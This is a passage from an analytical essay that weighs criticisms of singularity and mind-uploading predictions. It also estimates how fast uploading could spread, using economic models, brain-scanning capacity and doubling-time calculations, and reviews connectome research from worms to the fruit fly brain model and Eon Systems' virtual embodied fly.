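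Gilman takes his own explanation from the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who thought Marxism and fascism had tried to "immanentize the eschaton", or bring about the final judgment of history within ordinary time. He sees the same impulse in Silicon Valley, both among people who expect abundance and among people who expect extinction. In each camp, a small group of initiates thinks it is overseeing a technical process that will soon decide everything.

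Apocalypses have always included destruction. The Book of Revelation has plagues and a lake of fire as well as a new Jerusalem. This weakens the common defence that many people who expect superintelligence are afraid of it, and that it would be odd for a religion to promise its followers death. A movement that offers both heaven and hell is more like an apocalyptic religion than one that offers only heaven.

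The fear does count against the charge that these people *want* what they predict. A commenter on *uploads are impossible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, didn't expect human uploads, but thought that if there were any, AIs would kill them along with everyone else. The commenter was working to prevent this, and was baffled that people often confuse predicting something with hoping for it. Whether uploading is possible and whether it is good are separate questions, and any combination of answers is coherent.

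Kelly's "nothing in between" also isn't true of everyone in the debate. Hanson expects a strange economy full of uploads, which is neither heaven nor extinction. Gilman reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10%, and that Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Prophets don't usually give probabilities, but nobody has shown how to derive these ones, and Gilman also reports a complaint that Hubinger's has no basis.

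Another of Kelly's objections matters more for timing. He thinks people can recognise a singularity only in retrospect, as with the invention of language, and that the AI singularity will always seem "about to happen" because every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment before lift-off. He is right that exponential curves have no special point. But Solomonoff's equations give a specific date, which does get closer, so everyone can see if a prediction from a model like his is late. Kelly's objection works best against people who keep the prediction and quietly move the date.

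In *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, Kahn (2026) reads several well-known texts on the future as scripture. The first is Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036. Kahn sees no reason to think AI will do away with money by then, and compares Musk to a preacher who promises the millennium while collecting tithes. Musk does sell AI, cars and space rides, so it is fair to suspect a financial motive. But his prediction names a year, so anyone can check it in 2036.

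Kahn's reading of Bostrom is less fair. He treats Bostrom's 2003 paper on whether we live in a computer simulation as the founding of a religion, because Bostrom wrote that simulated people might hope for an afterlife and fear punishment from their simulators. Kahn says Bostrom argued that we probably live in a simulation, but the paper concludes only that at least one of three things is true: civilisations like ours nearly always die out before they can run such simulations, those that survive almost never run them, or we almost certainly live in one. Bostrom didn't claim to know which. The passage about the afterlife describes what might follow if the third were true, and has no bearing on whether anyone will upload a brain.

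### Fear of death

IEEE Spectrum's opening essay in 2008 directly criticized believers' motives, saying they predict fabulous advances in a period "so conveniently short" that they themselves can hope to live forever. It argued that someone obsessed with dying wants a conscious computer within 25 years, because one that arrives in 400 years would be no use to them.

The most famous believers did predict dates they could have lived to see. Kurzweil is 78 and expects uploading to become possible by the end of the 2030s, when he would be about 91. Aaronson (2008) mentioned in a blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*, that Kurzweil was taking hundreds of supplements a day to improve his chance of living that long. Vinge, who died in 2024 at 79, would have been 85 in 2030, the end of the period in which he expected the singularity.

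But people who want to live forever don't necessarily predict an early singularity. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he would hesitate for about five seconds before pressing a button to free the world from loneliness, disease and death. He still guessed that human-level AI would take many more centuries or millennia.

The people who expect superintelligence to cause extinction are a second counterexample. They expect it as early as Kurzweil does, or earlier, and take no comfort in that. A wish to escape death therefore can't be the whole explanation for why researchers think superintelligence is near. Those who expect to be saved and those who expect to die might still all be wrong for some other reason, such as spending their days with colleagues who think the same.

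So this complaint helps us judge predictions of when uploading will happen, which is most of what the two camps disagree about, but it tells us little about whether uploading is possible. A person who badly wants to be alive for an event will find it easy to accept a slightly optimistic estimate at each step, and a dozen such estimates can move the predicted date by decades. This is a reason to give less weight to dates near the end of the forecaster's life, and more to dates from people who have nothing to gain from them.

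### Hard advances in many fields

Aaronson's main reason for doubt came from his work on the theory of computation. People in that field can often state a problem clearly and know exactly what would count as a solution, but have no idea how to find one. They learn to look for an easier question that somebody will have to answer first. He thought "How can we stop death?" and "How can we build a human-level AI?" both depended on many easier questions that nobody could answer yet. He also warned that the further away a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal.

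He wrote that the "Rapture of the Nerds" was compatible with all known laws of physics and might even happen if humans survived long enough.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing his own ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible when they were a hundred years off, and *still* did when they were five years off. Aaronson had made a similar point about mathematics, that even the greatest mathematicians who had tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem couldn't tell how far away the proof was. By that reasoning, he had no good basis for guessing that AI was "centuries or millennia" away either. Given what AI can already do 18 years after his post, that guess looks far too long.

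In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), an article in the IEEE Spectrum issue, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized believers for taking a curve that describes computer chips and applying it to biology, medicine and the mind. One of his examples was the "lab on a chip", which can make many more measurements from a single drop of blood than older methods. He called this a fine achievement, but said nobody could do much with the data without great advances in physiology, pathology and systems biology. Doctors already had more measurements than they could use. A complete map of a brain's neurons could have the same problem.

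Another of his examples has turned out differently. In 2002, people could send a computer 2 bits a minute directly from the brain, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts extrapolated that the rate would reach the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann called this a fantastic vision, because sending the bits took exhausting concentration, and removing that obstacle would require knowing far more about how thoughts correspond to events in the brain. By 2023, experimental implants were letting paralysed people produce 60 to 80 words a minute, around half the speed of conversation, so the enthusiasts were too optimistic by years rather than centuries. Engineers got around the obstacle by decoding the brain's signals to the muscles used in speech, which didn't require understanding thoughts.

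Nordmann also denied that technology was accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and computers. Nordmann, then about 52, thought he had seen much less change. One reader agreed at first, but changed his mind when he tried to list the changes since about 1957 and found so many. Neither list measures the rate of change, because each depends on what its author chose to count.

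His best argument was that experts are sceptical of extraordinary claims in their own field, but in large projects have to take the claims of other fields on trust. An AI researcher may assume that the neuroscience will work out, while a neuroscientist assumes the same about the computers. The IEEE Spectrum issue contained some evidence for this. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi thought a machine would one day be conscious, but doubted that uploading would come in time for anyone then alive. The nanotechnology researcher Richard Jones criticised the nanotechnology, and the semiconductor researcher Bill Arnold found other faults in the vision.

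In AI, this pattern has since reversed. Gilman reports that Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, said the people closest to the technology are the most alarmed. On Nordmann's account, these specialists should be the hardest to impress with claims about their own field. Their views on AI therefore deserve some weight, but their views on brain scanning deserve much less, because they are outsiders to that field and have to trust other people's judgment.

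Of the four complaints, this is the strongest against sudden universal uploading. It doesn't depend on anybody's motives, and because every advance has to succeed, each extra one lowers the chance of having them all soon. Believers' one serious reply is that a superintelligence could make all the advances itself. They need to support that reply with an argument about what intelligence can do in a laboratory, rather than an appeal to "exponential growth".

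### Attention and money

Complaints about distraction go back at least to the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) dissented from the "cybernetic totalists", people inside the digital revolution who he thought had turned it into a dogma. Geraci lists Lanier and Nordmann among critics who think this kind of faith leads people to undervalue human bodies and lives and to neglect present problems. Nordmann gave an example from medical ethics, complaining that people were already debating what doctors should do when a chip detects every future disease, although no such chip existed and existing technologies were raising real problems.

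Aaronson's critique was milder. He thought people still needed to work on war, poverty, disease and climate change, whatever happened in 2045. But he saw nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives to the singularity, just as a few should worry about asteroids. He thought everyone else had less need to do so because some smart people already were.

Geraci collected some evidence on how much attention the idea takes up. In his survey, 30% of robotics hobbyists had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on the first graduate programme at Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found. Kurzweil also spoke to Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill, and Geraci credits him and other advocates with helping to double federal spending on nanotechnology research. But when Geraci visited the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon,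 where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims.

The sums are now far larger. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, notes that SpaceX was worth more than $2 trillion after its shares went on sale in June 2026, and that its pitch to investors relied heavily on the claim that superintelligence is near. Maréchal asks why anyone would bet the economy and the future of democracy on "cult-like beliefs". But investors can buy shares in an AI company simply because they expect it to make money, without believing in a virtual paradise, and they can be wrong about the profits for reasons that have nothing to do with religion.

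This complaint also can't show that a prediction is false. An astronomer who finds an asteroid on course for Earth would be right to draw attention away from poverty. Whether the singularity deserves attention depends on how likely it is and how soon it might come, so critics who call it a distraction first have to show that it is unlikely or distant. That is harder to show for superintelligence now than it was in 2008. It is still fairly easy to show for uploading, since nobody has uploaded a person. Someone who thinks superintelligence may arrive within a few years also has more urgent things to plan for than life in a computer.

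## The case for a gradual rollout

Gradualists expect that uploading everyone would take decades, even after a benevolent superintelligence had uploaded the first person. About eight billion people would remain. Each would need time in a scanner and then a computer to live on, and somebody would have to pay for both.

### What it would cost to keep people running

Broderick thought the pace of uploading would depend on the price of uploading a person and the price of keeping them running. At present, nobody could afford either.

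Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation of 86 billion very simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,012 graphics chips. It ran between 65 and 119 times slower than a real brain. If speed rose in proportion to the number of chips, one uploaded person would need roughly 0.9 to 1.7 million chips, and a power station to run them, to think at normal speed.

This price could fall a very long way, since a real brain runs on about 20 watts. Hanson (1994) imagined computers with tiny mechanical parts and estimated that an upload in a body 7 millimetres tall could think about 260 times faster than a person on 16 watts. Nobody has built such a computer, but the estimate shows how much improvement might be possible.

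Even if computing were cheap, uploading might still be expensive for latecomers, because they would have to compete for hardware with copies of the people uploaded first. Broderick noted that if the number of uploads exploded soon after the technology arrived, early adopters would take most of the available computing resources.

### Why copying could outrun scanning

Hanson explained the economics of copying with the example of an uploaded contract lawyer who is thinking about making a copy of herself. The copy would start with no money, so it would buy its hardware with a loan and repay it from its wages. If she expects the copy to find life worth living on what is left, she may well make one. She and her copies can keep doing this until wages for contract lawyers fall to the lowest level she will accept. Hanson thought that a large share of contract lawyers should by then be copies of her.

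The same reasoning applies to trades that no upload has learned yet. Even if uploading a person were very expensive and hardly anyone volunteered, existing uploads could borrow money, learn the trade and then copy themselves. An employer who wanted more workers would rarely need to scan another human. Hanson thought "billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads" might do almost all the work.

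File sizes give some idea of how much more it could cost to scan a brain than to copy an upload. Hanson assumed that a brain model might need 10¹⁵ bits of fast memory, or 125 terabytes. By Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate, detailed microscope images of one human brain would take up at least 16 million times as much space. They also note that the network inside a Google data centre can move 13 petabits a second, which would be enough to transfer 13 of Hanson's uploads.

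In *The Age of Em*, Hanson turned this into a book-length forecast about "ems", his word for brain emulations. He thinks ems will displace humans in most jobs once they are cheap enough, perhaps within a century. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he expects only a few hundred people, or perhaps a thousand, to supply all the original brains. Most would be among the most productive people alive, and each might have billions or even trillions of copies. According to an outline of the book, everyone else would live "comfortably on the margins of the em society".

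But Hanson's scenario, in which uploads come before human-level AI, doesn't fit a singularity very well. It depends on human minds being the best workers available. Hanson accepted that the upload era could end once AI could do the same work at a competitive price. If superintelligence comes first, it can do legal work without anyone uploading a lawyer, and the commercial reason to scan even the first thousand people mostly disappears.

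Without a labour market for uploads, the number of copies may not grow fast enough to push up the price of computing, but no lenders would be eager to pay for the first scanners either. People would buy uploading for themselves, as they might buy an operation, or a government or a superintelligence would provide it. The pace would then depend more directly on how much each scan costs and who is willing to pay for it.

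Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a broader version of the point about copying in the Cold Takes post *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. His "digital people" include both uploads of people like us and digital minds quite unlike us that still count as humanity's descendants. He thinks the ability to copy people and run them faster could produce unprecedented economic growth, and he considers escaping death by going digital, which popular culture concentrates on, "small potatoes" by comparison. He drew on Hanson's book, although he finds it too specific and doesn't expect a real digital world to resemble it much.

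Karnofsky's digital people could fill a civilisation without any of them being an upload of someone alive today. The world might therefore become mostly digital very quickly while nearly everyone now living stays biological. He also worries that whoever sets up the first virtual worlds could fix the rules for a very long time, since the inhabitants need not age or die. If he is right, people who upload twenty years later could have to live under laws that the first arrivals wrote.

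### How long the two populations could live side by side

In Hanson's forecast, people who never upload can stop working and still get richer, because they own shares in the companies that lend to uploads. But they would need to own those shares before their wages collapsed. In 1994, Hanson advised readers to diversify their investments and save more. A farm labourer with no savings can't follow this advice, and would lose her wages without gaining an income from capital. Hanson suggested taxing uploads and giving the money to people like her, but he admitted that political systems have often failed to make such deals.

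People with investments, however, might become rich enough to pay for their own uploads. Uploading in Hanson's economy could therefore be spread over a long period, with investors among the first and many of the world's poor among the last.

In *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a Scientific American guest blogger doubted that the queue would last. The blogger argued that very clever uploads would find a way to take all the income from biological humans, who would then die out unless the uploads chose to support them.

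Hanson had already replied that short people could in theory revolt and kill all the tall ones, but they know that blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. He thought violence was much more common between groups that live apart, so he wanted uploads to live, work and trade with everyone else.

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, thinks the speed of ems would make peace with humans very hard to keep. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, he points out that ems could live through years in a single day, so even a small risk of war in each em generation would add up to a high risk in one human generation. If ems ran 1,000 times faster than people and each em generation had a 0.1% chance of starting a war with humans, the chance of war within one human generation would be about 63%.

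The 0.1% is only an example, but Caplan's reasoning fits Hanson's own account of when groups fight. A community that lives through a thousand years while its neighbours live through one is about as separate from them as it can be. So in an economy like Hanson's, people might not all have decades to upload. The process could stop partway, with most people never uploaded.

### How fast institutions can change

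Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for gradual change in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they wrote that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention.

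Few procedures would be as safety-critical as destructive uploading, because a patient who regretted it couldn't go back. Hanson expected that most brain models that fell slightly short would go mad or attempt suicide, for instance because they simulated the hormonal control of emotions incorrectly. Any regulator who had seen a few such failures would probably demand extensive testing.

The law could also slow uploading. Someone whose brain has been sliced up is legally dead, so their heirs would inherit their savings and the upload would have no money to pay for its computer. Lawmakers could fix this, but they would have to do it in nearly 200 countries. Hanson thought some countries might ban uploading, or at least copying, although he expected that another country would then go ahead.

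Testing might be faster than it looks, however. The slowest part of many medical trials is waiting to see what happens to the patients, and an upload running 1,000 times faster than a person would live through ten years in less than four days. Amodei also points out that trials are often slow because most new drugs barely work, so detecting the benefit takes huge studies. When something works very well, it gets approved much sooner. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months, and he thinks they arguably should have taken about two.

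The COVID vaccines are also a good test of how fast institutions can reach everyone in an emergency. More than five billion people had received at least one dose by the end of 2022, about two years after mass vaccination began. But only about a quarter of people in low-income countries had had a dose, even though each cost a few dollars and vaccine factories already existed.

Even Amodei, one of the more optimistic writers on this subject, guesses that only about half of the health benefits of powerful AI would reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He notes that a vaccine is easier to distribute if people need it only once. People would also need to be uploaded only once, but somebody would have to keep the computer running forever.

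Kapoor and colleagues don't treat any of these obstacles as permanent. They criticise people who cite clinical trials as if that settled the matter, without asking whether testing could become faster, perhaps with computer simulations. They also think it is a mistake to resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Their argument is therefore a strong reason to expect some countries to be years ahead of others, but a weaker reason to expect that people who badly want to upload will have to wait decades.

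Slow institutions could even make the eventual change more abrupt. Hanson argued that if politics delayed uploading, computers would keep improving in the meantime, so the transition would be more sudden. Similarly, if every government banned uploading for fifteen years while engineers kept improving brain scanners for medical research, a large industry might be ready to start the day the bans ended.

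### How many scanners it would take

Even if every government approved uploading tomorrow, the equipment would still be missing. The images are the simplest starting point for estimating the shortfall.

At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre of brain contains 10¹⁵ voxels (three-dimensional pixels). A human brain is 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres, so it contains 1 to 1.4 × 10²¹ voxels. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that, at two bytes per voxel, the images of one brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). They cite an estimate that all the digital storage in the world came to about 16 zettabytes in 2025, enough for the images of six to eight brains.

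Imaging at a coarser resolution of 25 nanometres would cut the storage needed for one brain to about a sixteenth, or 128 to 180 exabytes, though neuroscientists would have to establish whether that is enough detail for an emulation. Compression can already shrink this kind of image by up to 128 times without spoiling the reconstruction of neurons. If engineers could combine both savings, the world's 2025 storage would hold the scans of 11,000 to 16,000 people. They could also delete each person's images once the upload was working, though Zanichelli and colleagues expect early projects to keep most of the raw detail because nobody yet knows which parts matter.

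The microscopes are a bigger problem than the storage. The fastest electron microscopes for this work scan tissue with 91 beams at once. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that 40 to 50 of them could image a mouse brain, which has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, in five years, or 200 to 250 microscope-years. A human brain is 2,000 to 2,800 times larger, so at the same rate it would take roughly 400,000 to 700,000 microscope-years.

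They also give a more optimistic estimate for the mouse, of twenty machines running around the clock for about four years. Scaled up in the same way, this comes to 160,000 to 224,000 microscope-years for a human. They suggest that imaging a human brain would need a facility the size of a modern chip factory, with thousands of microscopes. Even 5,000 machines would take 32 years on the most favourable of these figures and 140 years on the least favourable.

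Running one of these microscopes costs $1,000 to $5,000 an hour. At $1,000 an hour, 400,000 microscope-years would cost about $3.5 trillion. This is Broderick's first price, the cost of uploading one person, and it covers only the imaging.

If the world had a million of these machines and wanted to scan eight billion people in ten years, each machine would have to scan 8,000 people, or one every 11 hours. Each would currently need 400,000 to 700,000 years per person, so it would have to become about 320 to 560 million times faster, or about 130 to 180 million times faster using the more optimistic mouse estimate.

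These numbers describe today's machines, not a physical limit. In a newer technique called expansion microscopy, researchers soak brain tissue in a gel that swells, spreading the tissue out until its parts are visible under an ordinary light microscope. One team used this to image whole mouse brains in 24 hours per colour with a microscope that cost $250,000 at most, but the resolution was far too coarse to trace every neuron. Another team got fine enough detail from a standard microscope, but at only 17 million voxels a second, compared with 100 to 200 million for the best electron microscopes. Neither method is close to scanning a person in 11 hours, but both are only a few years old.

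AI would probably help most after imaging, when people still have to correct the mistakes of the software that traces the neurons. In one sample of human brain tissue, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, a whole human brain would take about 150 million working years. For a mouse brain, this proofreading makes up more than 95% of the cost of mapping. AI that did it for free would make the map at least twenty times cheaper, but it wouldn't speed up the microscopes.

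Past progress in brain mapping has been much too slow for uploading everyone. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping a neuron cost $16,500 for the first complete connectome, that of a tiny worm, and costs about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Researchers published the worm's connectome in 1986, so the cost has halved about every five years. If scanners sped up at that rate, they would take about 150 years to become 320 million times faster. Few people who expect superintelligence think progress would still be that slow once it exists.

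### How the growth rate changes the answer

The number of scanners would grow over time instead of staying fixed at a million, and a simple formula shows how much this growth matters.

Suppose the industry can upload *C* people a year at the start, and that this capacity doubles every *d* years. After *t* years, the capacity is *C* · 2^(*t*/*d*) people a year. Adding up everyone uploaded between the start and year *t* gives:

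total = (*C* · *d* / ln 2) · (2^(*t*/*d*) − 1)

Setting the total equal to *N* people and solving for *t* gives the time it takes to upload all of them:

*t* = *d* · log₂(1 + *N* · ln 2 / (*C* · *d*))

The table is an illustration, not a forecast, and assumes a starting capacity of 1,000 people a year and a population of eight billion.

| Capacity doubles every | People uploaded after five years | Time to upload eight billion |
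|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 5,600 | 277 years |
| 2 years | 13,000 | 43 years |
| 1 year | 45,000 | 22 years |
| 3 months | 380 million | 6 years |
| 1 month | everyone | 2 years |

The starting capacity matters little. If the industry could upload 100,000 people in its first year instead of 1,000, and capacity doubled every year, reaching everyone would still take nearly 16 years, a saving of less than seven years.

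Steady doubling would also look slow at first and sudden near the end. With yearly doubling, only about 1.5 million people would have uploaded after ten years, or one person in 5,400. It would take almost 16 years to reach the first 1% of humanity. The other 99% would follow in less than seven years, and half of everyone would upload in the final year. A journalist in year 12 could reasonably call uploading a luxury for the few, but most people would have uploaded within a decade.

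The formula favors the sudden view because it assumes that nobody refuses, that the industry never runs short of power or materials, and that the last villages are as easy to reach as the first cities. It also counts time only from when the industry can already upload 1,000 people a year. With today's microscopes, that rate would take at least 160 million machines.

The world economy doubles about every 15 years, according to Reason. If scanning capacity grew at that pace, uploading everyone would take nearly three centuries. But new industries often grow much faster than the economy as a whole, so a 15-year doubling time is probably too pessimistic for scanners.

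Hanson, at the other extreme, expects an economy of ems to double at least every month. He bases this partly on history, because the economy grew much faster in each past era than in the one before, and another such jump would bring the doubling time below a month. Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that this was an extraordinary claim and that Hanson lacked the extraordinary evidence to support it. Three or four eras are a small sample for predicting the next one.

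An economy made mostly of software could grow very fast without building many scanners, which need factories, electricity and precise parts. A reader joked under Caplan's post that GDP could easily triple every day if AIs and ems bought poetry from one another with bitcoin. For the number of scanners to double every month, the factories that make them would have to double about as fast, which may require factories that can copy themselves.

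If the physical economy did grow at Hanson's rate, though, doubling every month, cost would soon stop being a reason for delay. Uploading eight billion people at today's imaging price of $3.5 trillion each would cost about 250 million times the world's current yearly output. The economy would reach that level of output in 28 months. Most people might still not upload, but only because they didn't want to or because whoever owned the wealth wouldn't pay for them.

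Most of the disagreement about how fast uploading could spread is therefore about the doubling time. Two people could agree about the first upload, the laws and the price of computing, but one could still expect the rollout to take 22 years because they think scanning capacity will double every year, while the other expects two years because they think it will double every month.

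## What neuroscience would have to achieve to upload one person

Even with a million scanners, neuroscientists couldn't upload anyone unless they knew how to turn a scan into a working mind. For destructive uploading, they would have to preserve a person's brain, image it, trace its neurons, work out how each neuron and synapse behaves, run the resulting model, and check that it is a model of that person. Nobody has done all of this for any animal, even a worm with about 300 neurons.

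The table shows how far researchers had got by September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | all, in about ten animals | about half |
| Young zebrafish | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, corrections under way | about 80% |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | all | most of the brain, but without separating every cell |
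| Mouse | about 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | about 1 million |
| Human | about 86 billion | 0.00007% of the brain | about 100 |

### Preserving and imaging the brain

A brain starts to break down within minutes of losing its blood supply, so preservation has to begin quickly. In the laboratory, technicians usually pump chemicals through the blood vessels to lock the brain's proteins in place. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation gave a prize to researchers who had preserved a whole pig brain this way and then cooled it for long-term storage. Electron microscope images of samples from the brain showed well-preserved neurons and synapses. But the researchers began while the pig was under anaesthetic, and the procedure killed it. To preserve a human brain equally well, doctors might have to start at the moment of death or slightly before, which would be illegal in most countries.

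Nobody knows yet whether this kind of preservation is good enough. The chemicals keep the shapes of synapses but not the brain's electrical activity. That loss may not matter much, because surgeons sometimes cool patients and stop their circulation until the brain's electrical activity stops, and these patients still have their memories when they wake up. Long-term memories therefore seem to depend on lasting physical structure, though they may depend on molecules as well as wiring.

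Researchers have so far imaged only tiny samples of mammalian brain tissue. In the largest mouse sample, the MICrONS consortium imaged a cubic millimetre of visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before taking the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons there while the mouse was awake, so they have both wiring and activity data from the same animal. Projects now under way aim for ten cubic millimetres, only 2–3% of a mouse brain.

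The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre. Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) imaged a piece of cortex that surgeons had removed while treating a patient's epilepsy. The images took up 1.4 petabytes. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in them, but people had fully checked only 104 cells when the team first released the data.

Electron microscopes also miss most of the chemistry. They show a synapse's location and size, but little about which receptors it has or which ion channels a neuron uses.

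### Tracing the neurons

Tracing software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and people have to correct these errors. In 2018 researchers took 11.2 hours to trace each fly neuron by hand. By 2021 software had cut the human work to 19 minutes per neuron. The first complete map of an adult fly's brain still took 33 person-years of checking.

Mammalian neurons are harder to correct because they are larger and have more complicated shapes. Correcting just the nearby branches of one pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the mouse cortex, takes about 40 hours, which costs $400 even at $10 an hour. By January 2025, people had corrected about 1,700 neurons in the MICrONS sample, less than 2% of the total.

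The fall in mapping cost from $16,500 to about $100 per neuron compares a worm with a young zebrafish, so it makes mapping a human brain look cheaper than it would be. At $100 each, a person's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion to map, and many of those in the cortex would cost more than $100 today. However, about 69 billion are in the cerebellum, where most neurons are tiny and may be much easier to trace.

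Better AI could quickly reduce these numbers. Google's PATHFINDER system generates many ways of joining fragments, then uses a second model to pick out the results that look like real neurons. On good images, it let people correct neurons 84 times faster. If pyramidal cells benefited as much, the time per neuron would fall from 40 hours to about half an hour, and the cost from $400 to about $5. At $5 a neuron, tracing a whole human brain would cost about $430 billion, and two more 84-fold improvements would reduce that to about $60 million. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that training PATHFINDER on synthetic neurons has already made it faster and more accurate.

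### What the fruit fly's wiring can predict

The best evidence that researchers can turn a wiring map into a working model comes from the fruit fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of more than 127,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses from one female fly's brain.

Every neuron in the model follows the same simple rule. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts and drifts back to that level when no input arrives. When a connected neuron fires, it raises the voltage if it is excitatory or lowers it if it is inhibitory, and the change is larger if the two neurons share more synapses. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. The researchers took almost all the numbers from earlier work and adjusted only one themselves, the strength of a single synapse, which they assumed was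 the same throughout the brain.

They then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons. Activity spread to the motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube, just as it does in a living fly that tastes sugar. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, activity reached that neuron in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

The model also predicted that one group of taste neurons suppresses feeding, although earlier research had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. When the team used light to activate them in living flies, the flies were indeed less likely to extend the proboscis towards weak sugar water.

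The team could test 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% of them agreed with the experiments. This number makes the model look slightly better than it is. In one set of tests, the researchers activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, to see whether flies would extend the proboscis. The model was right about 101 of them, or 95%. But only 14 types had any effect, so someone who answered "no" every time would have been right about 92, or 87%. The model predicted that 11 types would have an effect, and 10 of them did, which is more impressive. On the remaining tests, the model's accuracy was 84%.

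The model makes some mistakes because its neurons stay silent until something activates them, whereas real neurons often fire a little even when nothing is happening. In living flies, a type of neuron called Phantom triggers feeding movements, probably by quietening a second neuron that was holding back a third. In the model, the second neuron is already silent, so activating Phantom does nothing.

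The model also leaves out gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between neurons, and most neuromodulation, in which chemicals change how neurons respond. This may explain why it failed to predict the importance of a type of neuron called Usnea. Blocking a gene that these neurons need to process certain signalling chemicals had the same effect on feeding as silencing the neurons.

Shiu and colleagues tested only feeding and the grooming of the antennae. Flies also walk, fly, fight and court one another, and researchers have counted more than 100 distinct patterns of movement. Still, the model worked remarkably well for such a crude one. If the fly is a good guide, an emulation may not need to copy every molecule.

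### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, connected Shiu's model to a simulated fly body. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) announced it as "a real uploaded animal". In the company's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean off virtual dust, walks on and starts to eat.

According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the simulation repeats a loop every 15 milliseconds. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. Activity spreads through the brain, and the software reads it from a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Separate controllers turn those commands into leg movements, which change what the fly senses next.

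Most of the skill of walking is in these controllers. Eon adapted them from ones that other researchers had trained to imitate real flies, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron steers the body or speeds it up. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, but the simulation uses only a handful. It also includes a model of the fly's visual system, which Eon calls somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

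Andregg gave the fly's "behavior accuracy" as 91%. This is almost certainly Shiu's 2024 figure for a brain with no body, since the numbers match and neither of Eon's posts describes a test of the embodied fly that could have produced it. Shiu's figure is the share of predictions about neurons, feeding and grooming that were correct, so it doesn't mean that the virtual fly behaves like a real one 91% of the time. A text quoted by Human Progress also attributes the accuracy to the 2024 model, but gives it as 95%, which matches the result of the tests on 106 types of neuron.

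Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington showed why a virtual fly that walks is weak evidence that a fly has been uploaded. The team connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Worms have no legs, so the skill can't have come from the worm's wiring. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, said that almost any random network might be able to do the same.

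Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, accepted that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly". His 2024 paper had included the right kind of check, which was to shuffle the connections. Eon could shuffle the embodied fly's connections too and see whether it still finds its food.

Better maps should reduce the need for borrowed controllers. The map that Shiu and Eon used covers only the brain. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps a male fly's brain together with its nerve cord, which is similar to a spinal cord. The map has 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types, and people have checked all of it. It appeared in *Cell* in September 2026, when Januszewski and Jain called it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Modellers can use it to follow a signal from the senses through the brain to the neurons that drive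 the legs.

The body may matter a great deal. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes another map of the fly's whole nervous system, published in June 2026. The map suggests that many local circuits share control of behaviour, which fits Stross's suspicion that the body would be one of the hardest parts of uploading.

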